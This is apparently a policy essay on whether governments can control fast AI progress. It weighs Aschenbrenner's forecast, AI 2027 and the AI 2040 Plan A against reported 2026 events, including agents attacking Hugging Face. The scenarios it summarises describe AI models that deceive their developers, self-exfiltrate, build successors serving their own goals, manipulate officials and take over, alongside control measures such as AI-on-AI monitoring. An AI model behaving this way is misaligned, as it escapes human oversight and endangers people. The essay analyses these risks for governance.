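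### Alarm arrives in 2026

The forecast runs to the end of 2028, so events in 2026 can test only its early steps. The alarm came roughly when Aschenbrenner said it would. In July, autonomous OpenAI systems broke into Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models. By October, voters were pressing lawmakers to curb AI or slow its development, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll for the November midterm elections said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice.

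The White House agrees with Aschenbrenner that the United States must stay ahead of China, but this shared concern has led them to different conclusions about who should control AI development. Aschenbrenner thinks the government should take charge of the companies, while Trump thinks it should avoid slowing them down.

### The Pentagon excludes a lab

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is the nearest thing in 2026 to an outright contest over control of a leading AI model. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), it then sought assurances that the military wouldn't use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. On 3 March 2026 Pete Hegseth,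 the secretary of war, declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws and barred its products from Pentagon contracts.

Anthropic sued in two courts, which ruled differently. On 27 August a federal judge in California rejected the designation under one law, which requires a risk that an adversary will compromise a military system. The judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that this law doesn't require hostile intent because it covers risks from "any person". By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the second ruling.

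The appeals court's reasons matter for Aschenbrenner's faith in checks and balances. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, says the judges resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. They gave weight to Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at a government agency, and to Anthropic's statement to the Pentagon that a possible operation would break its terms of use. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), they also excused the Pentagon for skipping procedures that the law requires. If AI systems take over work that soldiers and officials do now, a model that can refuse might partly substitute for a general who can refuse. The Pentagon regards a model's ability to refuse as a security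 risk, and the appeals court has agreed.

The designation gave the Pentagon more control over its suppliers, but no ownership of Anthropic or command over its models. Anthropic kept its restrictions and lost a customer. This is nearly the opposite of the Project, in which the state brings the leading labs together. The ruling could still push labs toward something like the Project. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the government may now be able to use the same power against other American companies whose restrictions get in its way. Labs that want military contracts therefore have a new reason to accept the military's terms.

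### A voluntary order, an accord and a task force

On 2 June Trump signed an order asking AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release. Participation is voluntary, and officials can't use the order to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). National security agencies may learn more about new models if companies cooperate, but the companies keep control. Biden's reporting rule also gave officials no power to block a release, but it was compulsory.

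The White House Accord of 29 September was voluntary too. The heads of leading AI companies promised internal controls and outside audits, and Trump called the commitment "morally binding". At first it changed only rhetoric. On 3 December administration officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If they keep to this schedule, the Accord will have changed how the labs work. But the companies choose and pay the auditors, and the government still can't enforce the Accord.

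Trump also signed an executive order on the day of the Accord, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). It changed only terminology, telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in most of their documents.

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, looks more like the small executive group in Aschenbrenner's mechanism. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the federal personnel office. They answer to the president and his chief of staff. Their first task is to report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the government's role should be. They will also look for ways to respond better to AI incidents, including by using existing government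 powers, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026).

By mid-October the group had started work and told the labs to report rogue behaviour by their systems. It warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A presidential announcement can't give the Force new legal powers, but the agencies its leaders run already have many. So far the Force has shifted responsibility within the government but has not changed who controls the labs.

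In Aschenbrenner's analogy, the Force is much closer to the Advisory Committee on Uranium than to the Manhattan Project. The committee first met in October 1939, about 26 months before the full effort began. The same delay today would put the Project's start in December 2028, at the very end of his window. One historical case is a weak basis for a date, but a slow start doesn't yet count against his forecast.

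### Shares in AI companies

Ownership of AI companies has changed less than the talk about it suggests. Trump said in June that officials would look into public stakes in the companies. Reports in July said that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent, while a source told Reuters that Anthropic had held no such talks. When TIME later asked Trump about taking stakes in the two companies, he replied "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

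His model is the government's 2025 investment in Intel, which bought about 9.9 percent of the shares for $8.9 billion but came with no board seat. A 5 percent stake in OpenAI would be worth $70 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation the company was seeking, but on Intel's terms it would give the government almost no say over what OpenAI builds.

Senator Bernie Sanders has made a much bigger proposal, a federal fund that would pay dividends to the public and help finance housing and other needs (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). The blogger Cameron notes in *Silicon Valley Socialism* (2026) that the bill would give the public half of the major AI companies, a portfolio that Sanders values at $7 trillion. If Congress passed it, ownership would move on a scale that Aschenbrenner didn't ask for. Whether control moved too would depend on the voting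 rights attached to the shares.

Cameron objects that AI companies are very different from the industries behind the wealth funds of Norway and Alaska, which Sanders cites as models. Public ownership could also make the state more reluctant to regulate AI companies, because a government with trillions of dollars in their shares would lose money whenever it slowed them down.

### Pressure on Nvidia's board

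The most dramatic use of executive influence in 2026 apparently involved no formal legal power. In Lau and colleagues' account, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, resigned on 12 November after acknowledging an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Five days later the board said it didn't intend to reinstate him. Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors to change their minds, and Huang had his job back by 23 November.

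The Washington Post reported that Pentagon leaders had considered threatening to use the Defense Production Act against Nvidia. The act wouldn't have let them appoint a chief executive, but they could have diverted Nvidia's production to less profitable military work until the board gave in, according to Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia*. The Pentagon denies that any such conversation took place, according to Hindustan Times' *Pentagon denies Hegseth, other officials weighed using Cold War-era law*.

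For a few days, the White House decisively influenced who ran the most important supplier of AI chips, without owning a controlling stake or citing a statute. This supports Aschenbrenner's view that companies would comply "voluntarily". But he expected suspicions of Chinese spying to make Washington lock down the industry. Instead, the president wanted Huang back in charge of the company, while the demands for tighter control came largely from Congress.

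### Legislators ask for powers of their own

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and their leaders have promised to investigate Nvidia and the administration's handling of chip exports. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill to require more reporting of safety incidents and to require audits when companies use AI to build new AI with little human involvement. A business group wants the government to have authority to halt deployment of models that could cause a catastrophe.

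California may act before the federal government does. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that on 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would let the state order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. These are only proposals, but they would give the state real control through published law. Aschenbrenner dismisses this route as too slow for an intelligence explosion, but it lets legislators settle who may stop a model, and on what evidence, before anyone has to decide in a hurry.

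## AI 2027 and the race between states

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story of a race to superintelligence between the United States and China. Nobody in the story settles in advance who is allowed to stop a dangerous model. By October 2027, China is two months behind, and a committee of ten has to decide whether to keep using the most capable AI in the world, which may be deceiving the company that built it.

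Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland holds first place in a forecasting competition run by the think tank RAND. They wrote *AI 2027* with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. Alexander, who also reviewed *The Age of Em*, rewrote the text to make it livelier. The scenario came out in April 2025 as a prediction, though Kokotajlo and Lifland say in the notes that they hope it doesn't come true.

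### How the authors wrote it

AI 2027 was drafted one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped and started again. The ending in which the race continues was written first, followed by a more hopeful one that branches off from the same point. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people role-play as governments, companies or AI systems, and on comments from more than 100 people.

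Working forward like this makes a writer ask what politicians would do next, given what AI can now do and what rival politicians have just done. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland accepts that so much detail makes the story less likely to come true, but he thinks working out the details is still valuable. He says the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median estimate when they began writing. By publication, they still thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

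AI 2027 describes its forecast as less reliable after the end of 2026, when AI starts to speed up its own development. During 2027, the systems of a fictional American company called OpenBrain go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming people at everything. AI 2027 says this could plausibly happen about five times faster or slower, so it might take ten weeks or five years. Congress could do little more than hold hearings in ten weeks, but five years would include at least one presidential election.

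### The politics, month by month

China makes the first big political move in mid-2026, when the General Secretary orders the nationalization of AI research despite his distrust of software companies. Export controls have left China with about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power, and its best company, the fictional DeepCent, is six months behind OpenBrain. Companies have to start sharing information immediately, but bringing all the best researchers together under DeepCent takes about a year.

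The United States does much less. In late 2026 the Pentagon quietly gives OpenBrain more work on cyber operations and data analysis, but bureaucracy and procurement rules slow this down. Many people fear that AI will take their jobs, and 10,000 of them protest in Washington.

In February 2027 OpenBrain shows officials Agent-2, which is nearly as good as the best human hackers and can run in thousands of copies. AI rises from fifth to second among the administration's priorities. A staffer drafts a memo for the president with options up to full nationalization. His advisers from the tech industry argue against nationalization, so he sets it aside and only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's contract. China then steals Agent-2. The White House puts military and intelligence personnel on the company's security team, and the president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage.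 Both countries move forces around Taiwan.

In May the Pentagon contract gives everyone who works on OpenBrain's models two months to get a security clearance. The company sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect political views, and AI safety sympathizers who might leak. AI already does so much of the work that losing them does the company fairly little harm. Aschenbrenner relies on people being able to refuse an illegal order, but in AI 2027 the people most likely to object are easy to replace months before superintelligence exists.

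In AI 2027, OpenBrain releases a cheap version of its next model in July and announces that it has achieved AGI. 25 percent of Americans approve of the company and 60 percent disapprove. Its competitors ask for regulations to slow it down, but they are too late because OpenBrain has the president's support.

By August, officials can see that AI is doing most of the work of AI research. They offer the public job training and unemployment insurance, then concentrate on beating China. They tighten controls on chip exports and wiretap OpenBrain's employees. If the American lead shrinks, they plan to use the Defense Production Act to transfer data centres from domestic rivals to OpenBrain, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20 to 50 percent. The Pentagon also draws up plans for strikes on Chinese data centres. Diplomats sketch an arms control treaty, but the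 administration would rather extend its lead, and Chinese overtures fail.

OpenBrain's safety researchers suspect that its newest system, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones they tried to give it. In October a whistleblower gives their memo to the New York Times. Congress issues subpoenas, and a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause. The White House expands its contract with OpenBrain to set up an Oversight Committee of company managers and officials. It also considers replacing the chief executive, but drops the idea after employees protest.

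### One vote and two endings

In *AI 2027*, two committee members' votes decide whether humanity survives. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the ending where humanity dies out, and 6–4 to slow down in the ending where humanity survives.

In the race ending, Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals. China's leader offers large concessions for a pause, and most Americans want to negotiate, but OpenBrain persuades the president to refuse. By the end of 2027, powerful members of Congress, the cabinet and the armed forces have access to the new system, and most of them talk to it for hours every day. Within months they accept nearly everything it recommends. In 2029 the two governments sign a peace agreement that their AI systems have secretly designed to benefit the AIs. Leaders still appear to govern until 2030, when the AI kills almost everyone.

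If the committee slows down, outside experts help OpenBrain expose Agent-4 and shut it down. The president then uses the Defense Production Act to close the AGI projects of five American rivals and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The rivals' chief executives cooperate in return for a role in the merged project. Executives and officials share power on an enlarged committee, and each member can read the others' conversations with the AI, which makes it harder to plot against each other.

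The presidential election still takes place on schedule in November 2028, and it is reasonably fair, mainly because the committee decides to give both parties the same access to its AI. The opposition candidate wants Congress to control the AI. The vice president replies that Congress would be too slow, and he wins easily. AI 2027 says it doesn't recommend this path. The success is uncomfortable because voters choose a president while knowing almost nothing about the committee that could have decided the result for them.

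### A year every week

In AI 2027, the AI R&D progress multiplier measures how many times faster AI algorithms improve with AI help than without it. It rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to about 50 in September 2027. By then OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human thinking speed. Each copy does roughly a year of human thinking every week, or about 26 years of it during a political process that takes six months.

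The table shows how much progress in algorithms would happen during a six-month political process if the multiplier stayed the same. In the story the multiplier keeps rising, so there would be more progress than the table shows.

| Date in the story | Multiplier | Progress in six months, at the old rate | What the US government is doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | 3 | 1.5 years | Adding security terms to a contract |
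| June 2027 | 10 | 5 years | Vetting OpenBrain's staff |
| August 2027 | 25 | 12.5 years | Writing contingency plans |
| Autumn 2027 | About 50 | About 25 years | Setting up the committee |

About half of normal AI progress comes from adding computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate. If algorithms improve at 50 times their normal pace, AI as a whole improves at about 25 times its normal pace, and six months would bring about 13 years of progress. AI 2027 also predicts diminishing returns, with Agent-4 soon reaching the limits of its design. A legislature that took six months to act might therefore miss one short burst of change rather than fall further and further behind.

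Hanson's ems sit in their own parliaments, so their politics speeds up along with their economy. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's AI researchers also form a kind of institution, a corporation inside the company that has its own divisions and managers and runs at the speed of its members. By mid-2028 in the race ending, its successor has lived through a century in six months. But no human belongs to the institution, and the president and the committee still think at human speed.

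The government can decide quickly only because so few people take part. About 50 officials and 200 OpenBrain researchers know what Agent-2 can do, and only ten of the researchers work on alignment. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a note that Congress and the courts can't stop the company because they are too slow, too poorly informed, and too divided or deferential to the president. Most of the public knows only the products that OpenBrain chooses to release. Britain has an agreement to test models before deployment, but OpenBrain decides that this covers only deployment outside the company, so the British government learns nothing about the company's best systems.

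In AI 2027, the Pentagon's slow procurement process has already produced a contract with OpenBrain, so in October the White House can create the Oversight Committee by amending that contract, without waiting for a law. If the government had only started negotiating that month, it might still have been discussing terms when superintelligence arrived in December.

### Progress behind schedule

Kokotajlo and Lifland compared the scenario with events in 2025 and found that progress on quantitative measures was roughly 65 percent as fast as they had predicted. They later revised the figure to "more like 75%". Their assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), was published by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the authors says that AI companies' revenue has exceeded the forecast.

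These slower rates could move the crisis to a different point in the electoral calendar. In the story, coding becomes fully automated in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 75 percent of the predicted pace this would happen around November 2027, and at 65 percent around March 2028. The committee's vote would move from October 2027 to about August 2028, when a president would have to decide in the middle of an election campaign, or to about February 2029, when a new president would have been in office for a few weeks. This is a rough calculation, since progress may not fall behind by the same proportion every year.

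The grading barely tests the political predictions, because the chapters on 2025 contain hardly any politics and the first major political event, China's merger of its AI companies, isn't due until mid-2026. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project asked readers to forecast public opinion for the year as well as benchmark scores and revenues, so some of the later politics may be easier to score. Other predictions will stay hard to check, such as whether a cabinet is privately frightened. A reader commenting on the forum version of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* points out a similar problem with the claim that a model is aligned, which nobody can grade until something goes wrong.

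In 2021 Kokotajlo published a scenario of the next five years, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* compares with what happened. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022, about a year and a half earlier. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which didn't come. Two cases don't prove much, but they are a reason not to assume that politics always lags behind a technologist's forecast.

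### Playing the president for an afternoon

Tabletop exercises are most useful for forecasting the politics, because forecasters can't extrapolate a president's decisions from a trend line. *AI 2027* has itself become the setting for such exercises. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes one in which a dozen people spent an afternoon playing out a race at the scenario's pace. Two participants played the president and his chief of staff, one represented everybody who works on AI safety, and the writer played a rogue AI.

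A game like this is good at showing how one side's move provokes the other. A player may notice that stealing a model makes sense for China even if it makes a later treaty harder. But the game is a poor guide to how fast governments work. Someone playing the president doesn't have to win over a committee chairman or wait for a judge, and a dozen people can't reproduce a divided Congress. Players also arrive expecting a crisis, while real officials first have to agree that they are in one.

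RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* shows that even people in a simulation found it hard to act against an AI company. In all three sessions, participants discussed when AI-enabled cyberattacks stop being a routine problem and become a national crisis. The state in the exercise had publicly backed and funded the company whose model was causing trouble, so to act against it, officials would have had to admit their own failure and harm a strategic asset. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download, with few safeguards, and the government lost what leverage it had.

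The president in *AI 2027* has much the same problem. OpenBrain is both the source of the danger and his best hope of beating China, and its executives are among the people telling him how great the danger is.

### Three companies instead of one

In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), Steven Veld imagines two American companies only a month behind OpenBrain. All three need customers and investors, so they sell powerful systems instead of keeping them secret, and the public learns much sooner what AI can do. When a hospital network has one of the systems update its software, four patients in intensive care die, and protests break out in several states.

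By the end of June 2027, Congress has passed a law requiring companies to give the government their most advanced models for national security tests. It has also approved $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI. In the original story, Congress has only issued subpoenas by October. Veld describes the law as "long-debated", which makes its quick passage more believable, because legislators already had a policy when the deaths occurred.

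The rest of the scenario moves much faster. On 10 October a whistleblower leaks evidence against Agent-4, and OpenBrain's two rivals merge. The president orders the merged company's AI and Agent-4 to test each other, then has Agent-4 shut down. In November he uses the Defense Production Act to transfer most of OpenBrain's computing power to the merged company. By then Agent-4 has copied itself around the world. More than a dozen governments begin using it because they don't want to depend on the United States.

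Washington offers 15 percent of its AI computing power to countries that accept inspections, and gives its closest allies limited votes on the Oversight Committee. In the original story, by contrast, allies see only obsolete models. On 4 December Iran attacks an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates. By the end of the month, less than twelve weeks after the leak, the United States, China and a few other countries have signed a treaty that temporarily shuts down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power.

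Kokotajlo says this "feels a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic" to him, but he takes it seriously because similar things happen quite often in the team's exercises. The exercises are weak evidence, since signing a treaty is much easier in a game than in reality.

The Cuban missile crisis is probably a better guide. After it terrified both superpowers in October 1962, they agreed to set up a hotline the following June and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in August, a little over nine months after the crisis ended. Their diplomats had already been discussing a test ban for years. Nine months is quick for a treaty between enemies, but Agent-4, at a year's worth of progress each week, would make about 40 years of progress in that time.

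Veld also assumes from the start that the American government responds more competently than it does in *AI 2027*. His story can show what such a government might do after a fatal accident, but it gives no reason to think that an accident would make a government more competent.

### Would anyone care, and would companies comply?

One reader replied to Veld that the public and the government wouldn't care, citing polls in which AI ranked as the least important issue. The reader thinks that four deaths in a hospital would make the news for a day, and that an accident might have to kill around 10,000 people to change anything. Even then, the reader says, the government would probably choose a bad policy.

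Later events have weakened the claim about the public. No AI accident had killed thousands of people by November 2026, yet the midterm exit poll showed that AI already mattered to many voters. In *AI 2027*, AI becomes the top concern of a fifth of Americans only in October 2027. The two questions are too different for an exact comparison, but public concern seems to have come earlier than in the scenario, even though the technology was behind the scenario's schedule. The reader's doubts about the government are harder to dismiss, because voters can care a lot about an issue and still get a bad law or none.

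Another reader would like the scenarios to name real companies, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would behave differently if they were in the lead. These differences matter a lot for the plan to take over rivals' data centres. Kokotajlo and Lifland admit that the takeover would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the chief executives resisted. They suggest that the government could win the executives over by bringing them into the project.

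That might work with some companies, but Anthropic chose to fight the Pentagon in court over a much smaller matter. More than 29 weeks passed between the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply chain risk and the appeals court's ruling. A year passes for Agent-4 every week, so a lawsuit of that length would last more than 29 years for it. A company that refused to hand over its computers might hold out until the race was over, unless judges let the government take the computers while the case continued.

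### What officials did after July 2026

Both stories depend on crises to make governments act, but a foreign threat pushes officials to go faster, while a dangerous AI gives them a reason to slow down. When China steals Agent-2, the president responds with new guards and cyberattacks. When OpenBrain's own researchers warn that Agent-4 may be misaligned, the government sets up a committee, and fear of China becomes a reason not to stop.

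The incidents of July 2026 were mainly of the second kind. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and the company found on 20 July that they were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported that month. No foreign government was behind either incident.

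Companies acted before officials did. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused some of its training for two weeks. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in early September, about eight weeks after the attack, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission was also looking into AI companies, but Axios reports that its inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role.

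On 25 September the United States announced that it would set up a channel with China for dealing with AI incidents. In *AI 2027* the two governments are still far from setting up such a channel in August of the following year, even though their systems are much more dangerous. The White House Accord came four days after the US announcement, the Super Intelligence Force twelve weeks after the attack, and Newsom's shutdown proposals in mid-November.

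The July attack can't explain all of this, because there were further incidents and public warnings in September. Even if it could, governments had mostly produced talks, inquiries and voluntary promises. Representative Trahan was still reworking her bill in November, while Veld's Congress passes its law within about two months of the hospital deaths. Even the Accord's January deadline for minimum standards is more than six months after the attack.

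A six-month delay is tolerable while people still do most AI research and can switch off a system that misbehaves. In *AI 2027*, a six-month delay that began when the memo leaked in autumn would last until well after superintelligence arrived.

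## Plan A and an agreed slowdown

If governments can't keep up with AI, they could try to slow it down. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, recommends this in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario released in July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Without the agreement, it would arrive in 2030, according to the group's announcement, *AI 2040*. Thomas Larsen, the lead author, told Axios that he wants the transition to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year" (*First look*, 2026).

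The announcement calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction", though the authors think it plausible enough to aim for. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, report the authors' estimate of its chances as 5 to 20 percent, and a risk of catastrophe of about 15 percent even if governments follow the plan. If governments ignored the plan, that wouldn't prove the recommendation wrong, but it would be a bad recommendation if they couldn't carry out its steps in time.

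### How the deal works

Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of Plan A, explains the agreement in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). By the late 2020s, several alarming episodes have convinced the US government that it has lost control of AI. Its analysts warn that China would pull ahead if the United States slowed down alone, so the president proposes that the two countries regulate AI together. China accepts because it has similar worries and because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie is better for it than second place.

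The two governments don't have to trust each other. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, and Washington or Beijing has power over nearly all of them. The governments order these firms to sell only to licensed customers. They also trace existing chips, using sales records and the high power consumption of large data centres, and move them to sites that the other side's inspectors can visit. Plan A estimates that this would account for 98.5 percent of existing chips. It assumes that China hides the other 1.5 percent, and calculates that a secret project with that many chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

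Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others keep building and selling models, but only at the inspected sites and only up to a capability limit that both countries raise together. They also have to share their research. Kokotajlo wants them to be open about "everything but the model weights" (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that outsiders can check their work. The hope, according to the subtitle of *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay on this part of the plan, is that "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that".

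In the mid-2030s the two countries stop raising the limit, when AI is about as capable as the greatest human geniuses. Companies run millions or even billions of these systems inside guarded data centres, where the connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI from rival companies and countries watches everything the systems do. The systems spend the following years on alignment research, and human monitors check anything suspicious.

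Around 2040, if the alignment work has succeeded, governments give AI the final say over their most dangerous powers. Presidents still make everyday policy, but an AI controls the nuclear missiles. Like Aschenbrenner's generals, it can refuse an illegal order, and it refuses to launch the missiles for someone attempting a coup.

### Slow AI and a fast economy

Even with the slowdown, society changes faster than it ever has. Kokotajlo told Semafor that he and his colleagues are "not exactly de-growthers". According to a footnote to the plan, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or about 70 percent a year, doubling every 16 months. If a legislature took two years to pass a law, output would almost triple in that time. By the mid-2030s only 8 percent of Americans do paid work, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

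The agreement gives governments more time to understand and control AI, but not much relief from its effects on jobs and wealth. The plan partly deals with these effects through policies that adjust automatically. In 2033 the United States starts paying each citizen a dividend of $25,000 a year, which rises with the production of computing power and reaches $1.6 million by 2035, after allowing for falling prices. Congress only has to vote for this rule once, whereas it would struggle to raise a benefit 64-fold in two years if it had to vote on each increase.

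The plan also relies on AI to improve political decisions. Alexander admits that cheap solutions are no use without the political will to adopt them. The authors hope that voters and politicians will come to trust AI forecasters that can show convincingly which policies will work. This could help institutions act faster, since people often argue for years about what a policy would do.

But relying on AI advice could also leave voters with little real control. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, officials lose control by accepting nearly everything their AI recommends. Voters in Plan A have safer AI systems from competing companies, and several years to compare the systems' forecasts with what happened. With the economy doubling every 16 months, though, they would often have to follow the advice before anyone could tell whether it was good.

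### Who has to act, and when

The table lists the main steps, with the people whose cooperation each would probably require.

| Date in the plan | Step | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | AI becomes the central issue in the US presidential election | Voters and candidates |
| 2029 | The United States and China agree to regulate AI together | Both governments, and Congress for money and new legal powers |
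| The next one to two years | Officials trace and move chips, and install monitoring equipment | Inspectors from both countries, chipmakers and data-centre owners |
| Early 2030s | Both countries begin raising the limit on capability | Both governments and their inspectors |
| 2033 | Americans receive the first dividend | Congress |
| Mid-2030s | Both countries stop raising the limit | Both governments and their inspectors |
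| About 2040 | AI takes final control of nuclear weapons and similar powers, and superintelligence follows | All participating governments, and probably their legislatures |

Negotiators have to reach the deal unusually fast, because superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. A president elected in November 2028 would take office in January 2029 and have a little over eleven months to sign an agreement that year. START, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, took nine years of intermittent negotiation, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*.

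*Total research transparency would be nice* describes the first deal as a rushed, crude stopgap, since diplomats aren't expected to finish anything as polished as START in that time. The two governments later build it into a mature system. Having the plan ready could also save time. Alexander argues that real political change happens during crises, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready then shapes what comes next.

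A president could save more time by signing an executive agreement, which, unlike a treaty, doesn't need a two-thirds majority in the Senate. But a later president could cancel it just as quickly. Barack Obama never submitted the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran to the Senate as a treaty, and Trump withdrew from it in 2018. Plan A would have to last through the American elections of 2032 and 2036 and any change of leadership in Beijing.

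Alexander accepts that the deal probably couldn't last fifty years, which is one reason the delay ends around 2040. He points out that New START, a successor to the 1991 treaty, expired in 2026. Hidden chips would also become more dangerous over time, and better chips and algorithms might eventually let someone train a dangerous model on equipment too small for inspectors to find. He also thinks a very long delay would leave people exposed to wars and pandemics that AI might help prevent.

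### Would the two countries keep to it?

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that the plan's verification system can catch a country breaking the rules but doesn't give it a reason to keep obeying them when leaders or the balance of power change. He also doubts that the system can work without trust, since each side would have to trust the other's initial count of its computing power, the monitoring equipment and the people who settle disputes.

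Rapid growth strengthens his objection. Alexander gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150 percent a year while China's grows by 100 percent. If they started at the same size, America's would be about nine times as large after ten years. The plan is meant to prevent this by confining the fastest growth to special zones that all the participating countries monitor. That may keep the balance steady, but inspectors would have to supervise much of the economy as well as the data centres.

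The two governments could also disagree in good faith about what the rules allow. In the plan's version of 2031, a Chinese company gets promising results with AI that learns on the job from relatively little data. Other companies and nonprofits soon notice, because the research is public, and a "frantic conversation" begins about the benefits and risks. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no way to settle such a dispute short of destruction. Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* lists "mutually assured compute destruction" as one of the plan's mechanisms. That might deter cheating, but it is a poor way to settle a disagreement over definitions. The two governments could fill this gap by agreeing in advance on a joint panel and a deadline for its decisions.

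Some people think the plan allows too much research. In the forum discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one reader fears that researchers will publish a far more efficient way to train AI, after which controlling the big data centres would no longer matter. The reader wants to restrict what researchers may tell each other. Others reply that the plan already tries to slow progress in algorithms, and that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. *AI 2040* also includes a stricter option, Plan S, which one of its authors says "might even be better than Plan A".

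In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) propose banning dangerous research. They believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but that the political will doesn't yet exist. In the 2025 version, they accept that it would give up America's lead in AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Plan A would also give up much of that lead, since it appeals to China by enforcing a tie. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject such agreements altogether, arguing from AI's potential to make states much more powerful.

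### A government that makes only good choices

The main objection to Plan A is that its American government is implausibly good. Alexander acknowledges that the United States "makes only good choices" in the scenario, while other countries behave naturally and try to thwart it when they have reason to. The authors explain in detail why China would agree to the deal, but they assume that the United States would do its part. That assumption has to hold from 2029 to 2040, through most of three presidential terms.

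Kokotajlo answered in his interview with Axios that it's "still good to recommend what would actually be good", even to people who probably won't listen. Alexander remembers him also justifying the plan as a floor. When a politician proposes to ban data centres or retrain workers, voters can ask where that policy would lead and whether the result would be as good as Plan A.

This is a reasonable defence of a recommendation, since advice is only useful if someone might take it, but it does little to show that politics can keep pace with AI. In *AI 2027*, arms-control overtures fail because the US administration would rather extend its lead. Plan A avoids this obstacle by assuming a wiser president.

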